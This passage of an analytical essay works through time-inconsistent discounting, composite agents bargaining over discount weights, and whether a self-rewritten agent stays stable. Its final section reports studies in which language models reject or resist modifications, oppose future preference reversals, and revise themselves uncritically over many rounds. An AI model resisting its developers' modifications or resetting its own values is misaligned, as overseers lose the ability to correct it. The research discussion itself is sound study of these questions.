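The household's 0.71 is higher than the simple average of 0.65 because saving benefits every later day, and Patience cares about more of those days. If each member first multiplies their utility by 1 − δ to remove this advantage, the weights add up to 2.86 instead of 3.5, and the household acts as if its factor were exactly 0.65. So a household that wants to use the average of its members' factors might not have to rewrite anything.

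If the household instead fixes its day 0 weights to dates, it keeps 71 per cent of its food on the first day, as before. It then keeps 74 per cent on day 1, 79 per cent on day 5 and almost 80 per cent on day 10. If the food doesn't grow, 7.7 per cent of it is left after ten days, compared with 3.5 per cent without the rewrite.

The constant factor of 0.71 depends on log utility. If utility is instead −1/c, where c is consumption, a household that plans around its later selves acts as if its discount factor were 0.72 when stored food grows by 25 per cent a day and 0.69 when it doubles every day. Foresight also affects saving in this case. The three-day food example suggested that sophisticated agents save more than naive ones when utility is more sharply curved than the logarithm, and Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024) prove this for any discount function in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the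 Sophisticated Agent?*

### Who would agree to a rewrite

Suppose the household can commit today to taking 15 on day 2 instead of 10 on day 1. At today's values, waiting gives Patience 1.6 more and Constantine 1.25 less. A household that maximises the sum of the two values will commit, but one that maximises their product will refuse. If each member has a veto, Constantine will block the commitment.

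In the food example, a rewrite changes every later meal. The next table compares several rewrites with no rewrite, still assuming log utility and food that doesn't grow. It gives the effect on each person as the percentage change in the initial stock that would be equally good for that person without a rewrite. The last column adds up the changes in the two people's utilities.

| Rewrite | Household's daily factor | Constantine | Patience | Change in the sum |
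|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constantine's factor | 0.5 | +22.5% | −58.0% | −3.93 |
| Average of the two factors | 0.65 | +11.5% | −16.0% | −0.65 |
| Equal weights fixed to dates | 0.65, rising towards 0.8 | −4.9% | +6.7% | +0.22 |
| Patience's factor | 0.8 | −21.6% | +10.1% | −0.003 |
| Weights of 0.65 and 0.35 fixed to dates | 0.605, rising towards 0.8 | +2.2% | +2.5% | +0.17 |

A household that maximises the sum would reject all three constant factors, though it would only narrowly reject Patience's. It would choose to fix its equal weights to dates, as the earlier argument about single agents implies. Constantine would veto this because he is better off if the present-biased household stays as it is. He would support a move to the average rate, but Patience would veto that.

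Constantine and Patience would both accept the rewrite in the bottom row. Constantine starts with a weight of 0.65 and Patience with 0.35, and the weights then shift according to Millner and Heal's rule. The household eats 33 per cent of its food on the first day instead of 29 per cent, then eats less for the next seven days and more from the ninth day onwards. Constantine likes the larger first meal and Patience likes the larger stock later. With a constant factor of 0.71, the household forgoes this gain, for the same reason that the composite with a permanent factor of 0.65 turned down a trade that both its members wanted.

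The subagents can therefore consent even when they share everything, but only if they can bargain over their starting weights. An AI whose designers gave it equal weights on two objectives may have no procedure for bargaining. If it maximises the weighted sum, it will tie the equal weights to dates, and the objective with the shorter horizon will lose as a result.

A composite of three or more subagents could vote instead. Suppose a third person with a discount factor of 0.7 joins the household, and every day they vote on what share of the remaining food to eat. With log utility, Constantine wants 50 per cent, the newcomer 30 per cent and Patience 20 per cent, whatever shares they expect the household to eat later. The newcomer's proposal is the middle one, so it wins every time. Pakhnin describes a 2017 proof by Borissov, Pakhnin and Puppe that this kind of voting produces the favourite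 plan of the subagent with the median discount factor, so the household would be time-consistent without rewriting itself.

This works only if they vote on shares. If they voted on amounts and took all later amounts as given, today's amount would have to be whatever food was left over, and they would have nothing to disagree about. Almost any plan could then result, as long as everyone expected it.

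Groups of people seem to be more patient than the median rule predicts. In a 2010 experiment by Shapiro with 176 subjects, which Pakhnin reviews, weekly discount factors were 2 per cent higher for pairs than for individuals, and 4 per cent higher for groups of four. In a 2019 experiment by Glätzle-Rützler and colleagues with 555 subjects, groups of three also decided more patiently than individuals. Pakhnin suggests that people apply different standards when they decide for a group. Group members can also persuade one another, so these results are a poor guide to subagents that only submit numbers.

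### Paying for consent

If Constantine and Patience consume separately, Patience can compensate Constantine for waiting. If she gives him consumption worth 1.4 today in return for taking the 15 on day 2, he is 0.15 better off and she is 0.2 better off. They can't make this trade when they share every meal, because she also eats whatever he eats today.

If they can trade freely between all dates, Constantine will keep trading his later consumption for her earlier consumption. With log utility, a division of food is efficient only if each person's share on a given day is proportional to their initial weight times their discount factor to the power of the time elapsed, which is Millner and Heal's rule again. With equal initial weights, Constantine gets 50 per cent of the food on day 0, 38 per cent on day 1, 9 per cent on day 5 and 1 per cent on day 10. Alcalá (2018), in *On the time consistency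 of collective preferences*, shows more generally that the rule can result from people optimising and sharing efficiently, without anyone imposing it. In his model, the group's discount factor for the next period is the average of its members' factors, weighted by the weights they have reached by then.

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, imagined families that live forever and differ in how much they discount the future. Families whose discount rate is below the interest rate save until more income could not make them happier, a state he called bliss. The others run down their wealth and borrow until they can barely live on what remains after paying interest. Society ends up in two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

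Later economists proved versions of this conjecture, and how badly the impatient do depends on whether they can borrow. As Pakhnin recounts, Truman Bewley showed in 1982 that with complete financial markets, the consumption of everyone but the most patient falls towards zero, because they have borrowed against all their future income. In Robert Becker's 1980 model, where people can't borrow, the most patient person eventually owns all the capital, but the others still live on their wages. Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved that in Ramsey's continuous-time model without borrowing, the most patient household owns everything after a finite time. Even a very small difference in patience produces these results, though a smaller difference takes longer to do so.

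Millner and Heal think most people would find such an outcome fair if the impatient had already had their share. In their example, twins Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune, which a planner divides equally. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of hers and Bertha has saved. A planner who resets their weights to be equal would take money from Bertha and give it to Ada. If the twins had annual discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8, log utility and no interest, then for every 100 each twin inherited, Ada would have 0.1 left and Bertha 10.7, so the planner would transfer 5.3. A planner who follows the weight rule would leave Bertha's savings alone.

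This argument is weaker when consumption is shared. Patience ate the same early meals as Constantine, so we can't say he used up his share as Ada did. The argument also doesn't apply when the people involved change over time. Millner and Heal imagine a country deciding how much oil to extract, with patient and impatient citizens in each generation. They expect each generation to weigh its own members' opinions afresh, because past and future generations have no vote. An AI system might resemble the twins if it kept the same objectives throughout, or the country if its developers replaced those objectives with every new version.

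A household that plans for what its later selves will choose can avoid leaving any member with nothing. *On time-consistent policy rules for heterogeneous discounting programs* studies a planner who can't commit to a plan and who gives equal weight to people who differ only in their discount factors. This planner gives everyone the same consumption at every date, and long-run capital reflects something like an average of all the discount factors. Constantine and Patience would each get half the food every day, so Constantine would never go hungry while Patience ate. They would save 71 per cent of the stock, as they do when they share meals, though both could do better by trading.

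Ramsey's conclusion also requires the parties to last forever. He considered people who care nothing for their heirs and who begin and end their working lives without capital. The patient ones save when young and spend their savings before they die, while the impatient ones borrow when young and repay later. Neither group comes to dominate, because each generation starts with nothing. Similarly, Patience has only 62 per cent of the weight one day after the rewrite, so the discount rate of a household that lasted two days would never get close to hers.

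### When patience does not win

Fixing weights to dates makes an agent more patient only if its impatience declines with delay. After the rewrite, the agent's discount factor from day m to day m + 1 is D(m + 1)/D(m), where D is its discount function on the day of the rewrite. The agent becomes more patient as time passes if this ratio rises with m, as it does for any weighted sum of exponential subagents, and less patient if the ratio falls.

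Lattimore and Hutter's agent that always looks two steps ahead is an extreme case. If, at the first step, it ties its discount weights to fixed dates, it will value rewards at the first and second steps equally and never give any weight to later rewards.

In the environment where the reward for stopping grows with every delay, the rewrite is an improvement at first. The rewritten agent stops at the second step for a reward of 2/3, as it planned, instead of postponing forever. But from the third step onwards, it values every plan at zero, whereas the original agent would still have cared at step 100 about steps 100 and 101. Similarly, a game-playing program that looked two moves ahead and rewrote itself this way would choose two moves carefully and then have no preference about the rest of the game.

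The self that makes the rewrite has no reason to avoid this, because it never cared about the third step. Designers would have a reason to prevent it, since they presumably want the agent to keep working. They could give the agent exponential discounting from the start, or stop it from fixing its weights to dates.

Even patient and impatient subagents with constant discount rates can produce an agent whose rewrite favours impatience. The maximin household, which judges each option by whichever member values it least, has discount factors for a single payment that fall from 0.8 to 0.5 as the delay grows. If the household fixed these factors to dates, it would treat single payments as Patience does on the day of the rewrite and as Constantine does from day 2 onwards. Once their utilities have been scaled, Patience values early payments less than Constantine does and so sets the household's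 rate for short delays, while Constantine values distant payments less and sets the rate for long ones.

The most patient subagent may also lose if the subagents are present-biased. *On a Simple Equilibrium with Heterogeneous Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting Agents* finds that with log utility, only one agent has any wealth or consumption in the long run, and that the winner depends on a combination of present bias and discount rate. Under the saving formula for quasi-hyperbolic agents, an agent with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.95 saves about 90 per cent of its wealth each period, while one with no present bias and δ = 0.92 saves 92 per cent. The second agent would probably end up with all the wealth, even though it is less patient about the distant future.

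New arrivals can also stop the most patient from taking over. Bouché and Pakhnin's *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* studies an economy that people keep joining with no wealth. Depending on the conditions, either the most patient own all the capital or less patient people keep some of it permanently. Something similar could happen in a composite agent that kept acquiring new objectives. If each one arrived with a fresh initial weight, an impatient objective added on day 10 would count for far more than Constantine, whose weight would by then have fallen to 1 per cent.

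## Whether the rewritten agent would stay as it is

An agent that rewrites itself to tie today's discount weights to calendar dates can still edit its code the next day. If it is a single agent, its discounting gives it no reason to undo the rewrite. The rewrite is less secure in a composite agent because it steadily shifts influence away from the impatient subagents, who would gain from undoing it.

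### Why calendar-date weights leave nothing to correct

Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, let an agent use a different list of weights at every age. Let dᵏₜ be the weight that the self at step k gives to a reward at step t. They prove that all the selves agree on the best plan in every possible environment exactly when

dᵏₜ = αₖd¹ₜ for every t ≥ k

where αₖ is a positive number that can differ from self to self.

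Half of the proof is immediate, since multiplying all of a self's weights by a common factor never changes which plan ranks highest. For the other half, suppose two selves disagree about how much one date counts relative to another. Monday's hyperbolic self gives Wednesday 2/3 of Tuesday's weight, and Tuesday's self gives it 1/2. If the agent can have a reward of r on Tuesday or 1 on Wednesday, Monday's self wants to wait when r is below 2/3, but Tuesday's self waits only when r is below 1/2, so any r in between produces a reversal. Lattimore and Hutter use the midpoint, which here is 7/12. The original choice between 16 and 30 also produces a reversal, since 16/30 is about 0.53.

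After the rewrite, every self gives Tuesday a weight of 1/2 and Wednesday 1/3, so αₖ is always 1. Each self will do what its predecessors would have chosen for it. If the agent considers installing another discount function, it will judge the result by its current weights. At best, the new function would lead to the same choices, and the agent expects any different choices to be worse.

This doesn't quite make the agent reflectively stable, because it wouldn't mind a change that never affected its choices. If the only choice it will ever face is between the 16 and the 30, a constant daily factor of 2/3 would serve it equally well. But it would leave its code alone if editing had even a slight downside.

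Designers can also build in weights of this kind from the start. Lattimore and Hutter discuss *power discounting*, in which a reward at step t has a weight of 1/t^β, where β is here an exponent above 1. With an exponent of 2, an agent at step 10 places about half of its remaining weight on the next ten steps, and at step 1,000 it places about half on the next thousand. It becomes more far-sighted with age without ever changing its mind, much like the rewritten hyperbolic agent. It also keeps a reason to explore, whereas an exponential agent eventually stops exploring because the benefits of new knowledge would come too late. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIµ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) reproduces several of the theoretical results in simulated agents with exponential, hyperbolic and power discounting. Because the agents were assigned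 their discount functions, the simulations test how such agents act, not whether they would keep their discounting.

### How much a small error matters

A real rewrite might contain rounding errors, or a clock that drifts. Lattimore and Hutter limit the harm this can do. They define the first self's *regret* as the value of its favourite plan minus the value of what happens when each later self follows its own favourite plan, both by the first self's weights. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

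regret ≤ ε + the sum, over k from 1 to T − 1, of the distance between self k's weights and self k + 1's

The distance between two selves is the total difference in their weights from step k + 1 onwards. T is the first step from which the first self values everything still to come at no more than ε.

The Monday example shows how tight this bound is. Only ratios matter, so halving the weights of 1 and 1/2 used by Tuesday's self doesn't affect its choices. The halved weights, 1/2 and 1/4, differ from Monday's only on Wednesday, by 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. With rewards of up to 30, Monday's regret is at most 30/12 = 2.5. It is actually 2, because Monday's self hoped for something worth 10 and got something worth 8. If Tuesday's reward were 15.01 instead of 16, Tuesday's self would still take it, and the regret would be almost 2.5.

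The regret is also the most that another rewrite could gain for the first self. An agent whose weights are slightly wrong will therefore leave them alone if a correction would cost more than that. (The bound assumes selves that don't try to anticipate their successors, so it is only a rough guide for a sophisticated agent.)

Small differences between successive selves can still add up to a large loss. In the environment that Lattimore and Hutter use to show that the bound is nearly tight, each self ignores the reward at its own step and counts later rewards in full up to a fixed date, so its weights differ from the next self's in only one entry. At any step, the agent can stop and receive almost 1 per step from then on, or continue and be able to stop later at a very slightly better rate. Every self continues, planning to stop at the next step, so the agent never stops. With T = 12, the first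 self expects a total of nearly 10 and gets nothing it values.

The bound is more reassuring for agents that discount consistently but can look only a limited number of steps ahead. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that looks ten steps ahead could lose a little over 2 out of a possible 6.5, while one that looks fifty steps ahead could lose about 0.05 out of almost 10.

### The date of the rewrite

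The rewritten agent gives up time invariance, so its preferences depend on when it made the change. Suppose two copies of the hyperbolic agent rewrite themselves, one on day 0 and the other on day 9. The table gives the weight each puts on tomorrow relative to today.

| Day | Rewritten on day 0 | Rewritten on day 9 | Never rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
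| 10 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 99 | 0.990 | 0.989 | 0.50 |

On day 9, offered either 16 immediately or 30 the next day, the first copy waits and the second takes the 16. The difference between them shrinks but never disappears, and neither copy wants to remove it.

For other discount functions, the date of the rewrite can matter much less or much more. Two quasi-hyperbolic copies that rewrite themselves on different days have identical preferences from the day after the second rewrite, because both then discount exponentially with the same δ. The date matters much more for copies that look only two steps ahead. One that rewrites itself at step 1 will care only about steps 1 and 2 from then on, while one that rewrites itself at step 100 will care only about steps 100 and 101.

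Counting time from the agent's creation would give all the copies the same weights. Miller and Yampolskiy define their clock as the time since the rewrite, but later describe it as the time since the agent was created. These are the same only if the agent rewrites itself on its first day. A nine-day-old agent that counted from its creation would have to give tomorrow 91 per cent of today's weight, although it wants to give tomorrow only 50 per cent. No self after the first would choose to count from creation, so designers would have to build that rule in.

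Miller and Yampolskiy also suggest that an agent only partly constrained by its past self might tamper with its clock, for instance by travelling close to the speed of light so that less time passes for it. A fully rewritten agent has no motive to do this, because slowing its clock would make its later selves less patient than it wants them to be. It rejects any other change to its weights for the same reason.

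Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, describe a group with consistent preferences as behaving as if time had a fixed origin. In their example of the twins Ada and Bertha, the day of the inheritance is a natural origin, but the day an AI happened to gain access to its own code is not. This doesn't give the AI a reason to change again, but it would make its preferences hard to justify to a copy whose origin is a different date.

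Copies with different dates can still share resources consistently. If they maximise a fixed weighted sum of their values, each date also has a fixed weight in that sum, so the pair never wants to revise its plan unless somebody resets the weights.

### Who gains from reopening the deal

Suppose Constantine and Patience have daily discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8, and on day 0 they fix their household's equal weights to dates. By day 5, Constantine's weight has fallen to 9 per cent. If the household then returned to equal weights and fixed those to dates, he would gain and Patience would lose. The next table gives each person's gain or loss as an equivalent change in the remaining food, assuming log utility, shared meals and food that doesn't grow.

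| Household returns to equal weights | Patience's weight just before | Constantine | Patience |
|---|---|---|---|
| On day 1 | 62% | +5.2% | −1.6% |
| On day 5 | 91% | +17.8% | −3.1% |
| Much later | Nearly 100% | +21% | −3.1% |

For the household as a whole, reopening the deal is a clear loss by its day 5 weights but a clear gain by equal weights. The rewritten household is therefore stable as long as it uses its current weights to judge changes to those weights. If it instead gives its members an equal say in such decisions, it will reopen the deal. If it did this every morning, it would be the same present-biased household it was before the rewrite.

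Constantine discounts exponentially, so he has wanted the day 5 reset from the start. But on day 0 that reset is worth only 0.5 per cent of the household's food to him, while Patience would give up 1 per cent to rule it out. So on day 0 they could both gain if he agreed never to reopen the deal in return for a slightly higher starting weight. By day 5 he has had the benefit of the early meals and would rather break the agreement.

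The planner returns to the twins after ten years and gives some of Bertha's savings to Ada. This also reopens a deal, though neither twin has broken a promise. The planner ignores Ada's extra past enjoyment because it can't be changed. One reason Millner and Heal give for siding with Bertha is that people may still benefit from remembering what they consumed, which Ada's current bank balance doesn't reflect.

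If the twins expect the visit, it will affect them before it happens. Half of anything extra that Bertha saves will go to Ada, and Ada can count on half of whatever Bertha has left. A composite agent that expects a reset has the same problem, because its patient part can't rely on keeping what it saves.

In Millner and Heal's oil example, the policy can change from one generation to the next without anyone breaking a promise. The country could keep its policy consistent by basing it on the sum of the lifetime utilities of everyone who will ever live there. But the citizens alive at any time would then have to set aside their own views on how much future generations matter, and Millner and Heal don't expect them to.

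Someone must have the power to reopen the deal. In a program, the subagents may just be terms in a sum, which cannot negotiate. In that case, their weights will shift as the code specifies. The more likely threat is from outside, such as a developer who notices that the system has begun giving little weight to its short-term objective and sets the weights back to equal.

### What would hold the bargain

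Millner and Heal's solution for the twins is property rights. The planner gives each of them half the money. Each can then spend her share as she likes, so the planner never needs to return. A composite agent could likewise divide anything its subagents can use separately, such as computing time. Such a division wouldn't help Constantine and Patience while they eat the same meals.

For shared resources, whether the rewrite lasts depends largely on what happens when the subagents disagree. If the old terms continue unless everybody agrees to change them, the bargain holds without outside enforcement. The household's plan maximises a weighted sum of its members' values, so no alternative is better for both, and Patience will block anything that helps only Constantine. If the old terms lapse unless everybody renews them, Constantine can refuse and force a new bargain, which would undo the rewrite.

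A third possibility is a plan that no self would want to reopen. Kocherlakota proposed a test for such plans in *Reconsideration-proofness* (1996), and Nozawa sets it out as three conditions in *A Computation Procedure for Reconsideration-Proof Equilibria* (2015). First, the plan must be a subgame-perfect equilibrium, so that no self gains by departing from it alone. Second, what remains of the plan must be worth the same after every possible history. Otherwise, a self with a worse continuation would switch to the better one that follows another history. Third, no other plan that meets the first two conditions can be worth more.

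The rule of saving less forever after a single lapse fails this test, because the punishment makes the future worse for the selves that have to carry it out. Some other plans pass. In an example Nozawa takes from Kocherlakota, each self chooses an amount of indulgence between 0 and 1. Its score for the period is that amount minus twice the next self's choice, and it also cares, though less, about later periods' scores. If no self shows restraint, each chooses 1 and every period's score is 1 − 2 = −1.

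Suppose instead that each self indulges half as much as the one before, starting from 0. Everyone then abstains, and every score is 0. If one self lapses and chooses 1, the next chooses 0.5, so the self that lapsed scores 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. The next self scores 0.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 0. The lapse gains nothing, and the next self loses nothing by following the plan, so that self has no reason to forgive the lapse and start again from 0.

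Today's self would prefer to indulge fully and have all its successors abstain. That plan fails because tomorrow's self would want to restart it and indulge fully too. If each self minds its successor's indulgence only as much as it enjoys its own, the best reconsideration-proof plan is worth the same as no restraint at all. Requiring a plan to be reconsideration-proof can therefore rule out every gain from self-control. Later work found that some problems with state variables, such as a stock of food, have no reconsideration-proof plan.

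*Individual and Collective Time-Consistency* (Asheim 1997) uses a single concept to cover both consistent planning by one person and renegotiation-proof agreements between several people. This suits a composite agent, which has to satisfy both its later selves and its subagents. With calendar-date weights and a veto over changes, the household satisfies both, because its later selves agree with the plan and its members can't agree on a better one. Without the veto, it satisfies only its later selves.

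### Steady behaviour from an agent that wants to change

An agent can behave predictably forever and still want to rewrite itself. The present-biased saver with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95 saves 93 per cent of its wealth in every period when it plans around its later selves. If it could set β to 1 from the next period, its later selves would save 95 per cent, which it would value as much as having 6.5 per cent more wealth. Every self is in the same position, so the agent always wants to make this change, but an observer could not detect that from its saving.

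The rewritten household, by contrast, behaves less steadily but has no wish to change its discounting. The share of food it keeps rises from 71 per cent to almost 80 per cent, and it may decide the same choice differently on the first day and a week later. An observer who judged the stability of each household's design by how steadily it behaved would therefore be wrong about both.

Looking for ways to exploit the agent wouldn't help much either, since trades can't drain money from an agent that acts as if its tastes never changed. In one quasi-hyperbolic case that Selden and Wei analyse, the agent acts as if it had a fixed utility function that discounts the future more steeply from the present than an exponential one would, but less steeply than its real preferences do. To find out whether such an agent wants to change, someone would have to offer it the chance.

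### Agents that optimise imperfectly

So far, the rewritten agent has always calculated correctly. Tětek and colleagues show that an agent that optimises only approximately can deteriorate exponentially, because serious damage at a distant step looks negligible after discounting. Without self-modification, the agent would choose again at that step and lose at most its margin of error, ε, as measured by its values at that step. Self-modification lets an early self commit later selves to a mistake that it barely noticed, and the mistake can be larger if the agent discounts more steeply.

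The same reasoning gives a milder result for the rewritten hyperbolic agent. Its weight on step t is 1/t, so the damage it might overlook is ε × t. With ε = 0.01, that is 0.67 at step 67. An exponential agent with a factor of 0.9 could have lost the maximum of 10 by then. Fixing hyperbolic weights to dates therefore makes an agent more careful about faults that appear late, but doesn't make it safe.

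These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues leave out correction by human operators. Their separate result on agents with the wrong discount factor supports the claim that a consistent agent would keep a rate its designers consider wrong. That result assumes exponential discounting, so it doesn't cover an agent whose selves disagree.

### Language models and changes to themselves

The first direct evidence on language models concerns systems that newer ones have long since replaced. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 which of two cards they would rather have in the card game Dominion. They repeated this for every pair in sets of six cards and looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They then showed the model a cycle and asked whether it wanted to change its preferences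 to remove the cycle. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles and, unlike GPT-3.5-turbo, chose to remove them every time under all six wordings of the question.

Lucassen and colleagues worried that models might drop some of their high-level preferences as they became better at long tasks. When a plan isn't working, a good planner has to reconsider the goal behind it. If it steps back far enough, it may examine a high-level preference for the first time and reject it. Something similar could happen to a naive present-biased agent, which would behave as it always had until a long project made it notice that its plans kept failing.

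But a willingness to remove cycles doesn't imply a willingness to remove present bias. On any one day, a present-biased agent's preferences contain no cycles. Monday's self and Tuesday's self each have a consistent ranking, and the conflict is between the two rankings. A model could therefore remove every cycle in its preferences and leave its discounting as it was. GPT-4 also only stated a preference, and doing so didn't change the model.

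*Utility Engineering* (2025) comes closer to the conflict between selves. It measures how much models dislike a described future in which one of their preferences has reversed. Larger models were more opposed to such reversals, especially severe ones. Present bias makes an agent's preferences reverse as time passes, so this attitude might give a model a reason to rewrite its discounting. It could also make the model refuse the rewrite if someone else proposed it. The experiment doesn't separate the two because it covers reversals in general, not specifically those that an unchanged discount function produces. It also doesn't show that the models would act to prevent a change.

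A model's answers about being modified may also depend on how it describes itself. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports on 30 variants of language models fine-tuned to describe themselves differently. Some variants rejected modifications more often than the original models did, and a self-description could have this effect without mentioning any goals. All the choices were hypothetical and made in a single turn. If the effect carries over to real choices, a model might keep or reject a new discount function for reasons unrelated to how it discounts.

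*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) had models revise themselves repeatedly. Their core value words survived many rounds, but according to the study, a model can keep the words while its behaviour fails to improve or gets worse. The models also differed greatly in when they stopped. Claude stopped immediately, while GPT-4o, a much older model, continued for 101 iterations. None of the models allowed for chance variation in their own tests, and they accepted changes based on a single generated conversation. In this respect they resemble Tětek and colleagues' approximate optimiser, which accepts changes whose harm is too small for it to detect.

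Whether the agent stops editing itself is worth measuring for discounting too. A single agent that fixed its weights to dates should edit them only once, however many chances it had, while a composite whose subagents could renegotiate their bargain should keep revising its weights. But stopping is informative only if the model can tell whether an edit helped. A model that stops after one careless test may have missed a remaining inconsistency, and one that continues for a hundred rounds may be reacting to noise.

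The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats it as an open question whether goals persist when systems based on language models revise their own methods of improvement over long sequences of updates. It notes that once a revised system chooses its own successors, any guarantee about the earlier version needs checking again. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem is such a guarantee. It protects the rewritten discount function only while the agent judges new changes by its present weights. If a later update led the agent to judge them by the weights it would have afterwards, the theorem would no longer apply, and the agent might replace the function again.
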